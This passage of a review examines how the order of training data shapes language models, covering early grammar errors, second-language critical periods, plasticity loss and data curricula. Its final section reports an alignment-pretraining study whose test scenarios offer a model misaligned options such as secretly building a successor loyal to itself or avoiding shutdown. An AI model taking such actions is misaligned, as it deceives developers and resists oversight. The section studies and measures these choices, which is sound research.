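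In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model for either 2 or 32 passes through the same mathematics examples before reinforcement learning. The two versions began reinforcement learning with similar accuracy on a standard test, 15.2 and 15.8 percent, but the one with 32 passes improved much less. The team attributes this to lost plasticity, but part of the reason may simply be that the overtrained model's answers varied much less, which left reinforcement learning few alternatives to reward.

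Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest counterpart to the first robot experiment in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*. They used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and began one run with 200 updates on a single small batch. After normal training on the rest of the data, this model was still worse at mathematics than one trained without those initial updates. They did not extend the later training to see whether the gap would close, and 200 updates on one batch is far from normal practice.

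They also tried resets. Their full method, which also mixes old and new data and adds an SFT loss, raised the average score on six mathematics tests to 28.4 percent, compared with 27.2 percent for repeated rounds of DPO without resets. The resets account for only part of this gain. With the rest of the method unchanged, resetting one type of weight matrix halfway raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 41.7 to 43.0 percent, but applying the reset to all layers lowered it to 37.8 percent, about where the model had been before any of this training.

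Nikishin and colleagues reset weights to random values, whereas this method moves a language model's weights partway back to their values before fine-tuning. *When RL Fails after SFT* proposes a remedy that does the same. Resetting a language model to random weights would destroy what it learned in pretraining, and no replay buffer of manageable size could restore it. A partial reset can weaken an error from the current stage of training, but it also pulls the model back towards any error it already had when that stage began.

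## Early grammar errors and first-language traces in language models

Language models also pick up errors during pretraining, even when no one has corrupted their data or rewarded bad replies. Grammar errors are convenient to study because researchers can test grammar at every checkpoint, long before a model can hold a conversation.

### Errors that appear early and remain

In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model with about 125 million weights, using the design of Meta's OPT models. They trained it on 100 million words of text that is closer to a child's experience of language than ordinary web text, going through the text 20 times in 30,800 steps. At many checkpoints during training, they tested the model on BLiMP, a standard set of 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. Each kind has 1,000 pairs of similar sentences, one grammatical and one not,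 such as "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?"

The test compares the two sentences' perplexity, which measures how unexpected a sentence is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p(word | preceding words))

The model gets a pair right if the grammatical sentence has the lower perplexity. To follow a whole category through training, the team computed a gap:

gap = log(total perplexity of the grammatical sentences) − log(total perplexity of the ungrammatical ones)

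A positive gap means that the model leans the wrong way. The team averaged the gap over the first 30 percent of checkpoints and again over the last 30 percent, which sorts the categories into four groups:

| Early preference | Late preference | Number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 34 |
| Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |

Because the gap uses totals, a few very improbable sentences can decide its sign. Suppose that in 999 of 1,000 pairs, the grammatical sentence has a perplexity of 100 and the ungrammatical one 110. If the grammatical sentence in the remaining pair has a perplexity of 20,000 and the ungrammatical one 100, the whole category counts as wrong, although the model got 999 pairs right.

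Manna and colleagues take the empty last row as a sign that the model's basic organisation forms early. Every correct preference survived, while 9 of the 33 wrong ones were reversed. A tenth wrong preference, on the agreement of verbs with irregular plurals, had also become correct by the last five checkpoints. If early preferences had simply frozen, right and wrong ones should have been equally stable. Later training was evidently still correcting errors, though in most categories it had not finished by the end of the run.

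### The evidence for a turning point

The team places the turning point near step 6,000, about a fifth of the way through training. One of the two methods they used to find it, CUSUM, compares the average gap before and after each checkpoint and picks the checkpoint where the two averages differ most. That checkpoint was, on average, step 5,542 for the lasting errors, 7,351 for the categories that were right throughout and 20,367 for those corrected late.

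The first of these averages is misleading because the method found no change near step 6,000. It picked step 2,300 or earlier for 18 of the 24 lasting errors, and step 7,650 or later for the other six. The method also tends to pick checkpoints near either end of a run, where one of the two averages is based on very few measurements.

The second method looks for a change in the overall distribution of the gap. The step it identified was between 3,450 and 9,750 for every category and averaged between 6,200 and 7,000 in all three groups, including the errors that training corrected much later. The method may be detecting a change in the model as a whole rather than the moment when a particular error forms. The attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different words, offer some support for this. Their overall size was nearly the same in every layer at first and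 began to diverge across layers between steps 4,000 and 6,000.

A shrinking learning rate, one possible cause of the lasting damage in image networks, can't explain these errors. The listed settings include a 32,000-step warm-up, during which the learning rate rises from zero. Training stopped before the warm-up ended, so the learning rate never fell.

### Misleading word pairs

Manna and colleagues suggest that common pairs of adjacent words, or bigrams, mislead the model. One BLiMP category contrasts "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". To detect the error, a model has to connect "about" with the missing object at the end of the sentence. But in a large collection of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. Based on adjacent words alone, the ungrammatical sentence has an average perplexity of 96,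 compared with 1,351 for the grammatical one.

According to the Bigram Hypothesis, a model early in training predicts each word mainly from the one before it. If the word pairs strongly favor the wrong sentence at that stage, the model keeps preferring it as training continues.

There is good evidence that models pass through such a stage. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The models' predictions first resembled the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs (bigrams), then of longer sequences. As they came to resemble the frequencies of longer sequences more closely, they resembled those of shorter ones less, especially in larger models. Overall, the models moved past the bigram stage, although they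 could still have kept particular errors from it.

The evidence that bigrams cause the lasting errors is weaker. Manna and colleagues judged each category by hand, already knowing how the model had behaved. They set aside five of the 24 lasting errors because the test sentences were odd or badly matched, and another five because the gap was very small. In 12 of the remaining 14, they judged that the word pairs favoured the wrong sentence. They also judged that word pairs or slightly longer sequences favoured the right sentence in all 30 usable categories that the model got right throughout. They planned a more systematic test using a bigram model built from the training text.

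In the category with John's bikes, the model got the pairs wrong when the noun was plural but did very well when it was singular. "Fixing bikes" is a normal sequence of words even in the ungrammatical question, while "fixing bike" is not. The model therefore seems to have relied on the neighbouring words in both cases rather than learned a false rule.

### Other reasons for the errors to last

An early error can persist for reasons other than its timing. In the image experiments, the harm remained after the blur ended. In this experiment, the misleading word pairs stayed in the text, and "about" followed "is" as often in the last pass as in the first. The pairs are more like the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which remain useful to the network throughout training. A model that stopped expecting "about" after "is" would predict ordinary text less well.

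The model could learn the grammatical rule and still fail the test. "To" is about three times as common after "irritating" as after "about", which reduces the ungrammatical sentence's advantage from 649 to roughly 216. If the model's probabilities match these frequencies, it must assign the ending "talk to" more than 216 times as much probability in the grammatical sentence as in the ungrammatical one to prefer the grammatical sentence overall. A model that assigned it 100 times as much would clearly have learned something about the missing object, but would still be marked wrong.

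Some of the test items are also unfair. One category is meant to test whether a model distinguishes verbs that need an object from those that don't, but its grammatical sentences use rare verbs, while many of the ungrammatical ones contain very common prepositions. For example, it contrasts "Robert has saluted" with "Robert has gone to", and the differing parts have bigram perplexities of 5,112 and 84. Manna and colleagues excluded the category from their assessment of the hypothesis for this reason, but it is still one of the 24.

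Some constructions may simply be hard to learn. Manna and colleagues note that Bunzeck and Zarrieß found many of the same categories persistently difficult for ten other models. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a similar test for Romanian, reports lasting trouble with two of the same areas: which noun a word like "himself" can refer to, and which parts of a sentence a question can ask about. It also finds that accuracy rises steadily each time the amount of training text is multiplied. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on language models' syntax, reports that larger models and those trained on more text score higher on BLiMP. Some of the 24 errors might therefore disappear in a larger model trained on more data, even if its early training went the same way.

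Manna and colleagues trained one model from one random seed, so they had no matched run to compare it with. A direct test would remove the misleading sentences from the first 6,000 steps of one run and from 6,000 later steps of another. If early exposure matters more, the first run should end with fewer errors. Manna and colleagues propose steering the model at this early stage but report no such experiment. Their results show that early errors can last through 30,800 steps of training on the same text, but not that the errors would survive a change in the data or that the same misleading sentences would do less harm later in training.

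### Learning a second language late

Experiments on second languages vary when learning begins. People who start a language after childhood usually end up less proficient than those who start early, and researchers disagree about whether brain maturation or the experience of learning a first language causes this. Language models don't mature, so a critical period in a model would have to come from learning itself.

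Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained GPT-2 (137 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million) models. Each model made six passes over 600 million tokens of English and 600 million of German or Finnish. Some models trained on both languages together from the start, while others finished all their German or Finnish training before starting English.

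The models that started English late did as well as or better than those that started earlier, both on BLiMP and in predicting English text. They should have done worse if a first language made later learning harder. With 48 passes through each language, the two schedules gave almost the same results, so a much longer first phase didn't create a critical period either.

The late starters had one advantage, because they trained only on English at the end and did not have to retain their first language. They lost most of it as a result. Models trained only on English did best, but they also had twice as much English training text, so their lead doesn't show that starting with another language did harm.

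Constantinescu and colleagues could produce a critical period by adding a penalty, called elastic weight consolidation, once the first language was complete:

loss = loss on English + λ × Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²

Here θ_i is the current value of a weight, θ*_i is its value at the end of first-language training, and F_i is its Fisher information, the measure that Achille and colleagues used to track critical periods. The penalty for changing a weight is larger the more the first language depends on it, and λ sets the penalty's overall strength. The team chose λ so that the models ended up about equally good at both languages. These models kept much of their first language but learned English much less well. Even with 48 passes, their English never rose above a certain level, so the penalty limited how much they learned as well as slowing them down.

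This penalty is a form of anchoring. In these experiments, the first language resisted later training only when the researchers deliberately protected it. The penalty must also be strong enough to have an effect. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi, 2026) found that the same kind of penalty reduced the movement of important weights by only about 6 percent in a much smaller model.

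The result is limited as evidence about post-training. Constantinescu and colleagues restarted the learning rate when English training began, which they acknowledge may have made the models artificially plastic. Pawlak's blurred-image networks also recovered much better after such a restart. A model that began English with the small learning rate left over from its first language might do worse. A first language also differs from an error, because English text rarely contradicts what a model learned from German, while corrected ratings directly contradict flawed ones.

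Average scores could also hide a critical period for particular rules. In *Probing for experience-driven critical period effects in a large language model*, Muller, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore tested individual grammatical rules from earlier studies of human learners. Learning patterns varied by rule, but the researchers mostly found no human-like critical period.

### When the order does matter

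The order of training can affect a model even without a critical period. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 15 first languages and introduced English at the start, or after 16,000, 32,000 or 48,000 of 64,000 steps. Training on the first language continued alongside English. The learning rate stayed constant after a short warm-up, which avoids the problem of the restart.

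A later start also meant less English, so the team ran a second comparison in which only the order differed. One set of models received the first language alone and then both languages. The other set received the same unequal amounts of the two languages, mixed from the beginning. The team placed a first-language translation before each pair of English test sentences and counted how often it changed the model's choice. The translation corrected more choices, but also introduced more errors, in the models that had started with the first language alone. The difference between the two sets was larger for the introduced errors.

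This is a case of path dependence, and recent training can't easily explain it. In the models that started with one language, English began at step 32,000 and then made up half of the text, which is a quarter of the whole run. These models saw twice as much English in the second half as the models with the constant mixture, yet their first language still interfered more with their English. But the team measured this interference by putting first-language text in front of the English, and the models were still training on that language, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect would last if the first language stopped.

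### Speech models

People who start a language late often keep a foreign accent, so sounds may be a better place than grammar to look for a critical period. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained HuBERT, a speech model, on recordings of parents talking to young children, first in Japanese or French for 5,000 to 120,000 steps, then in English for 120,000 steps. They tested whether the model could tell which of two short clips, such as "dig" and "dog", matched a third clip from a different speaker.

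Models that started training on English later did as well as or better than those that started earlier, the opposite of what a critical period would predict. When English came first, models that had trained on it for longer lost more of their accuracy in English after switching to another language.

None of the models that started with Japanese or French became as good at English sounds as a model trained only on English, even though all of them had 120,000 steps of English. This looks like lasting harm, and the models that switched earliest did worst. But HuBERT learns by predicting labels that an earlier model has assigned to the sounds, and for the models that switched, this earlier model had been trained on Japanese or French. The first language therefore continued to influence them throughout English training. A model that switched after 5,000 steps, for example, learned English from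 labels produced by a poorly trained model of another language.

### Relearning a forgotten language

International adoptees often lose all conscious knowledge of their first language, yet some relearn its sounds unusually quickly. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in speech recognition models with 109 million weights. For example, they trained a model on German for 8,400 updates, then switched abruptly to French. They left out the usual late reduction in the learning rate to rule out small final steps as the reason the traces survived.

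The model soon lost its German. To measure this, the team connected its encoder, which processes sound, to the part of the original German model that produces text. After 4,000 updates on French, this combination predicted 25.9 percent of German tokens correctly, compared with 25.4 percent when it received the wrong audio, so its predictions were essentially based on the preceding text. The model's French became as good as that of a model trained only on French (93.6 versus 93.7 percent accuracy).

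However, some of the German remained inside the encoder. The team froze the models and trained a simple classifier to identify German speech sounds from each layer's activity. The classifier did better on the model that had once learned German than on the French-only model, especially in the lowest four of the encoder's 12 layers. In those layers, the model's representations of German recordings were also slightly more similar to a German model's. This similarity stopped declining after about 15,000 updates on French.

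The team then trained the models on German. The model that had forgotten German reached 70 percent accuracy in 14.3 percent fewer steps than the French-only model. Some of this advantage could have come from knowing any second language, or any Germanic one, so the team also compared it with a model that had learned English before French. The model with early German still needed 12.8 percent fewer steps than that model. Nearly all of the advantage therefore came from German itself, so the model had kept a latent trace of it.

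To find out where the advantage came from, the team exchanged blocks of layers between the model with early German and the French-only model. They briefly retrained the connections on French so that the exchanged layers worked with the rest of the network, then taught both models German. Exchanging the lowest four layers left the smallest difference in relearning speed. The abstract says the advantage disappeared, but the main text says only that the exchange removed a significant fraction of it.

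Exchanging the lowest layers gives better evidence than the similarity between layers because it changes the suspected cause and leaves most of the network as it was. If the advantage shrinks after the exchange, those layers contributed to it. Similarity alone can't show this, since early German might have left a mark in the lowest layers and separately sped up relearning through changes elsewhere in the network. The team also exchanged the middle and upper layers in the same way. If the exchange itself had caused the loss, the advantage should have shrunk about as much in those cases.

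Plantinga and colleagues suggest that low-level features persist because everything above them depends on them, so changing them would disrupt the whole network. This agrees with the blurred-image experiments, in which the lowest layer's filters also retained effects of early training. But early training did no apparent harm to the speech models, which learned French as well as the French-only models did and reached 80 percent accuracy in 30 percent fewer French updates.

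The experiment also doesn't show that German had to come first, because the team varied how long the models trained on German before the switch but did not insert the same amount of German in the middle of French training. More early training did not always leave a stronger trace. Averaged over four language pairs, the trace was strongest when models switched after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates and slightly weaker after 8,400, although it kept growing in the English-to-French models.

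## The order of pretraining data and the size of the model

Most of the models in the grammar and second-language experiments had only about 100 million weights. A larger network might have enough spare capacity to learn new material without reusing the parts that early data shaped. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) tested this by first training networks of different sizes on the wrong data. In image tasks, this did lasting harm to small networks, but wide ones recovered almost completely. The results for language models are harder to interpret.

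### Primacy sensitivity

Harwani and Zheng compare two runs of a network with N weights. One begins on the target data, which the network is supposed to learn, and the other begins on something else. Both then go through the same second phase, which is mostly target data. Primacy sensitivity is the gap that remains however long the second phase lasts:

Δ(N) = lim (t → ∞) [ target loss after starting on other data − target loss after starting on target data ]

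Here t is the number of training steps. The limit excludes delays, because a gap that eventually closes counts as zero. In practice, the team trained until performance on the target stopped improving.

In the image experiments, small networks with two hidden layers learned to recognise handwritten digits, items of clothing or Japanese characters. The harmful first phase lasted 30,000 updates and used the same kind of pictures with random labels. The second phase lasted 120,000 updates, one in four of which used a new set of randomly labelled pictures. The learning rate stayed constant, so a falling learning rate can't explain the results.

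Narrow networks trained first on random labels ended up much less accurate than equally narrow networks trained first on the real task. The gap shrank sharply as the networks got wider and nearly vanished in the widest. By the end of training, the narrow networks had also forgotten most of the original random labels, so testing what they remembered would not have revealed the cause of their lower accuracy.

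To find the source of the harm, Harwani and Zheng listed the units that responded most strongly to the randomly labelled pictures after the first phase, and those that responded most strongly to the target pictures at the end. They measured overlap as the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list has 100 units and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The overlap generally fell as the networks widened, and roughly tracked primacy sensitivity. Two random lists of the top 10 percent would overlap by about 0.05 at any width, so the decline isn't just due to having more units to choose from.

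The team concludes that wide networks learn the target with units not already used for the early data, while narrow networks have to repurpose units. This is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, because the team did not test whether the harm returns when a wide network can't use unused units. The overlap between the units active for the early data and those active for the target also rose again in larger networks when the threshold for counting a unit as active was high.

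### Language models that start on other data

Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. Some trained on English for the first half of training, and others trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, every model trained on the same mixture of three parts English to one part other data. At all three sizes, models that started on any of the four other kinds of data ended with a substantially higher loss on English than models that started on English.

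But the models that started on English were also trained on far more of it. The largest model trained for 86,000 steps, of which 75,250 were English if it started on English and 32,250 if it started on something else. Suppose, hypothetically, that English loss falls by 6 percent each time the amount of English training doubles. Then the model that started on something else would have a loss about 8 percent higher because of the difference in exposure, even if the order of training had no effect.

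The study has no control that separates the two explanations. The difference in exposure would not matter if the second phase were long enough, but it was only as long as the first. Harwani and Zheng consider each phase largely sufficient for convergence. However, the largest model read only 1.4 billion bytes of text in total, roughly a third of a token per weight, and language models usually keep improving with far more text than that. The image experiments are more convincing because the two runs made 120,000 and 90,000 updates on the target and accuracy had levelled off.

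### The same data in a different order

Hwang, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Language Exposure Matters*, matched the amount of exposure. They trained models with 110 million weights for ten passes over 100 million tokens of English, Dutch and Chinese. In the mixed runs, all three languages appeared throughout. In the staged runs, the model trained first on the main language alone and then on equal amounts of all three. Each staged run had a mixed counterpart trained on exactly the same text, repeated the same number of times.

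The mixed run had a higher average score than the staged run in all 15 pairs. The average difference was about 0.6 points when the main language made up 50 to 70 percent of the text, and about 2.4 points when it made up 80 or 90 percent. The languages introduced late did worst. With 80 percent English, staging lowered the Dutch score from 46.6 to 40.8 and the Chinese score from 44.4 to 40.2, while the English score hardly changed.

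This is better evidence that order matters, though Hwang and colleagues ran each version only once. It doesn't show that the early language caused the damage, because the learning rate also fell during training. With 80 percent English, the other languages first appeared after 70 percent of the run. If a single learning rate schedule covered both stages and ended near zero, the rate had dropped to about a quarter of its peak by then. Constantinescu and colleagues restarted the learning rate schedule when their models switched to English, and learning English late did not hurt those models.

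### Adding later data early

Harwani and Zheng propose a remedy called Exposure Therapy. At each training step, the method has a fixed chance of replacing the scheduled batch with one from data that would otherwise appear mainly later. In the main test, this chance was 30 percent, and the replacements came from a fixed tenth of the English text. Replacements continued throughout training without changing the total number of steps.

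The remedy lowered English loss in every combination of model size, early data and English dataset. It also raised the share of English steps from 37.5 to about 56 percent, so some improvement would be expected. The average loss over English and the other data fell as well, which Harwani and Zheng take as evidence that the model used its capacity more efficiently. But an average can improve even if the model gets somewhat worse at the other data. A more direct test of whether timing matters would give another model the same extra English only in the second half and check whether the model that received it earlier still did better.

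In smaller experiments with text classifiers, smaller models needed higher replacement rates. The smallest needed 20 to 30 percent to reach 90 percent of the accuracy of a model trained on the target from the start, while the largest needed little or none.

Developers usually train on general English first and specialised text later, so the team also reversed the order. The remedy generally still helped. But when they removed English from the second half of training in the 100-million-weight models, early exposure barely changed the final loss on code or mathematics. It still helped with German and Finnish, and it reduced how much English the models forgot.

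### Plasticity loss comes later in larger models

Harwani and Zheng suggest that repurposing units is difficult partly because networks lose plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* measured how long plasticity loss takes in models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the tables that convert between tokens and numbers. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the team trained a temporary copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

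At first, training on other languages usually made Vietnamese easier to learn, but the trend eventually reversed at every model size. The two smallest models began to get worse after the first cycle, while one with 83 million weights kept improving until the seventh. The changes were small. The largest model's average loss while learning Vietnamese fell by a little over 1.5 percent before it began to rise.

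The team fitted a power law to the point at which the trend reversed:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of weights. Doubling the size of the model multiplies the number of tokens before the reversal by about 1.8. The law predicts a reversal after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. By this estimate, the smaller Olmo 3 model, which was pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, would not have reached the reversal. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the measurements, and some of the measured models lie well off the fitted line.

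Plasticity loss of this kind is unlikely to explain the gaps in Harwani and Zheng's language models, because the largest of them trained on only about a five-thousandth of the text needed under the power law. Larger weights, barely active units and badly focused attention all became more common in some of the multilingual models. As in the warm-started image networks, however, none of these changes consistently tracked the decline.

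### Sorting the pretraining text

A developer can also reorder pretraining data without dividing training into stages. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained the Pythia family of language models on 300 billion tokens. They sorted the text by the age at which people typically learn its words, by word frequency or by the variety of its verbs, and compared the results with random order. They tested all four orders on models with 14 million to 410 million weights, but only random order and sorting by verb variety on a model with a billion weights.

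In models with up to 160 million weights, random order caused the loss to rise again late in training and the strength of the output layer to become concentrated in a few directions, which limits the predictions the layer can express. Sorting the text largely prevented both problems. The differences between random and sorted order had mostly disappeared at 410 million weights and were also small at a billion. Runs of 10 to 60 billion tokens would have been too short to show the effect, even in the small models.

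Data order affected some skills much more than others, a difference that an overall score could easily hide. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of sentence with a question word by about 9 percentage points on average, but gave no benefit at 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points.

Reversing the verb-variety order removed most of its advantage in accuracy, so the direction of sorting matters. But sorting also changed when the models saw different sources. Sorting by frequency, for example, put much of the computer code early and much of the ordinary web text late. Elgaar and Amiri therefore can't tell whether the difficulty of the words or the type of text made the difference. The results also don't show that the early text had more influence than the text at the end.

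### Early exposure that shows only later

These comparisons all test for a difference at the end of training. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found that early data can have an effect that such a test misses. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on general web text, trained them on a small collection of texts about music, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, they had also mixed part or all of the music collection into the web text during pretraining.

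The team continued the music stage until the loss stopped improving. At that point, models with and without earlier exposure to music text predicted it about equally well. After the chemistry stage, however, the models with more exposure during pretraining had forgotten less about music. The earlier exposure therefore had a lasting effect that was not visible in the loss at the end of the music stage.

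Models with earlier exposure had also seen more music text in total. To remove this difference, Feng and colleagues gave every model one pass through the music collection and varied only how much of it came during pretraining. Moving music text into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after the music stage, but better at it after the later chemistry stage. Harwani and Zheng's experiments with language models lack this control.

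The team explains the result with a two-layer linear network like those in the pathway model, where a feature of zero strength gets no gradient and never grows. Pretraining on mixed data gives the network features that only the music text uses. If music makes up a fraction α of the mixture and a feature has strength β in the music text, its effective strength in pretraining is αβ, so a small share of music can be enough if β is large. Later training on chemistry doesn't activate these features, so they stay unchanged. Without early exposure, the network can learn music only by adjusting features that music shares with other tasks, and training on chemistry then overwrites those adjustments.

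The benefit was less consistent in models with a billion weights. It appeared with music and with Tulu 3, a modern collection of instructions and conversations. With an older instruction dataset, early exposure did not noticeably improve how well the skill survived fine-tuning. The team also fine-tuned a released 7-billion-weight model on chemistry. The model forgot about four times less on assistant training examples that were already familiar to its base version than on unfamiliar ones, even when both were equally easy for the assistant model before the chemistry training. This agrees with the main result, but familiar examples may differ from unfamiliar ones in other ways.

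"Early" here means at any time during pretraining, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first few thousand steps. In Lu and colleagues' study, safety text protected refusals only when it came at the end of pretraining. Besides early exposure, randomly switching off units during the music stage also helped the skill last, including in models that had seen no music in pretraining.

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, tested the very beginning of training. Before any language, they trained a model with 135 million weights to keep track of a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. This warm-up used about 1 percent as many tokens as the language training and made almost no difference to how well the model predicted text. But after fine-tuning on questions that require several steps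 of reasoning, the model scored up to 3.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than one without the warm-up.

Placing the same exercise partway through language training produced a smaller gain. Placing it after language training produced no average gain, even with the best learning rate the team tried. The order may matter because a later exercise leaves the model less language training in which to build on it. The advantage of the early exercise remained after 2.7 billion tokens of language.

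The content of the exercise also mattered. Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed. These models did worse on the reasoning questions than models with no warm-up, although they predicted ordinary text about equally well. A small change at the start of training can therefore make a model worse at a particular skill without affecting its general loss. Fine-tuning consisted of only one pass through 20,000 questions, so more of it might have closed the gap.

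Models can also retain information about the order of their training data that has no known effect on their behavior. *Fresh in memory* (2025) describes a model that was fine-tuned on six datasets in sequence, then on all six together for 30 more passes. A simple classifier could still use the model's internal activity to distinguish names in the first dataset from names in the last, although its accuracy on artificial data fell from over 90 percent to about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

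If faults persist the way music knowledge did, flattering examples in pretraining could leave a latent trace that survives correction. The comparison may not hold, though, because Feng and colleagues studied useful knowledge, and learning chemistry displaced music only incidentally, while a correction directly opposes the fault.

### From these models to deployed ones

The experiments differ even more in how much text they use than in the size of their models:

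| Training run | Weights | Tokens seen per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Harwani and Zheng, largest model | 1 billion | about 0.35 |
| Hwang and colleagues | 110 million | 9, counting repeats |
| Feng and colleagues, largest model | 1 billion | 19 |
| Elgaar and Amiri, largest model with all four orders | 410 million | 730 |
| Olmo 3, smaller model | 7 billion | about 840 |

Size alone may not predict how much early data matters in the models behind leading chat assistants, which are much larger than the smaller Olmo 3 model. Extending the trend with size would suggest that early data hardly matters in them, but Harwani and Zheng's explanation depends on a model's capacity relative to its data, and the Olmo model has far less spare capacity by that measure than their largest model. The model in the table closest to it in this respect is the 410-million-weight Pythia model, in which the order of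 the text made little difference. That comparison used ordinary text and no second round of training, so it could not have detected a latent trace of the kind that Feng and colleagues found.

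## When alignment-related data enters pretraining

A developer who wants a well-behaved assistant can start before post-training, by changing what the pretraining text contains about harmful requests or about AI itself. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) recommends this because unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them. A separate question is whether it matters when in pretraining the model learns them. If primacy bias applied here, the earliest text would have the most lasting influence. The opposite possibility is recency, where the most recent text has a disproportionate influence. Recency is the simpler expectation for gradient descent, because every new step can overwrite the effects of earlier ones.

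### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text contains a lot about AI, from science fiction villains to research on AI risk. A model that is later told to act as an AI assistant might behave the way this text describes. Tice and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They used other language models to write millions of articles, stories and lecture notes in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. For one model, documents in which the AI behaves well made up about 1 percent of the text in both stages. Another model received a similar amount of text in which the AI misbehaves, and a baseline received neither.

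The main test had 2,671 questions, each with two actions to choose from. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The misaligned action always offers some advantage, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown. Before post-training, the baseline chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing. The text about well-behaved AI cut this to 9 percent, and the text about misbehaving AI raised it to 51 percent.

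The benefit of the good text also extended further than the harm of the bad text. The team had written its documents to match the situations in the main test, so it added 1,503 textbook questions that had no matching documents. On these, the good text cut misaligned choices from 40 to 6 percent, while the bad text made no difference. But the good text had to be fairly close to the test, since stories with kind AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, helped much less.

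All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO. The team tested them with a system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of the conversation, saying the model was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. The baseline now chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, and the model trained on the good text chose it 9 percent of the time. The model trained on the bad text chose it 21 percent of the time, so it also ended up better than the baseline.

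Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, an idea they take from earlier work on toxic text. This can't be the whole explanation, because part of the improvement came before post-training. The model's rate of misaligned choices fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of bad text had not changed. They found no clear reason for the drop.

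### The same text, early or late

Bad text did cause lasting harm when it came late. The team trained further models that saw the synthetic documents only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of training. Others saw them only in an extra stage of a billion tokens after midtraining, half of which were synthetic. These are the rates of misaligned choices on the main test, with the same system prompt after post-training:

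| Added text | When the model saw it | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| Misbehaving AI | Throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% |
| Misbehaving AI | Midtraining only | 67.2% | 42.3% |
| Misbehaving AI | After midtraining | 73.5% | 42.6% |
| Well-behaved AI | Throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Well-behaved AI | Midtraining only | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| Well-behaved AI | After midtraining | 0.9% | 9.4% |

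Before post-training, models that saw the bad text only late were well below the baseline, by 22 percentage points if they saw it in midtraining and 29 if they saw it in the extra stage. Post-training removed more than half of this difference, but the models still ended about 9 points worse than the baseline, which is behavioural persistence. They had read less than a tenth as much of the bad text as the model that saw it throughout.

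Adding the good text only in midtraining gave about four-fifths of the benefit of adding it throughout training, but only about half without a system prompt.

The table also allows a nearly matched comparison of early exposure. The model that saw the bad text throughout and the one that saw it only in midtraining received the same midtraining mixture, so they differ mainly in the 5 billion tokens of bad text that the first saw during pretraining. That model's final rate of misaligned choices was 21 points lower, the opposite of what we would expect if early errors became fixed. Early exposure to the good text also lowered the final rate, by about 5 points with the system prompt and 11 without one. Early text about AI therefore had a lasting benefit here, whether the AI in it behaved well or badly. Perhaps the model benefited from learning early about the situations the text described.

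That interpretation depends on very few models. The team trained only one of each kind, and each took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $35,000. The error estimates reflect variation between question wordings, not between training runs, so nobody can tell how much chance differences between runs contributed to the 21 points.

The learning rate also favoured the late text. It fell from 0.0003 to 0.000012 during pretraining, then went back up to as much as 0.000225 for midtraining and again for the extra stage, so the model trained on the late documents in larger steps. In the extra stage, these documents also made up half of the text instead of 1 percent. The same documents might have had less influence at the end of a single schedule with a steadily falling rate.

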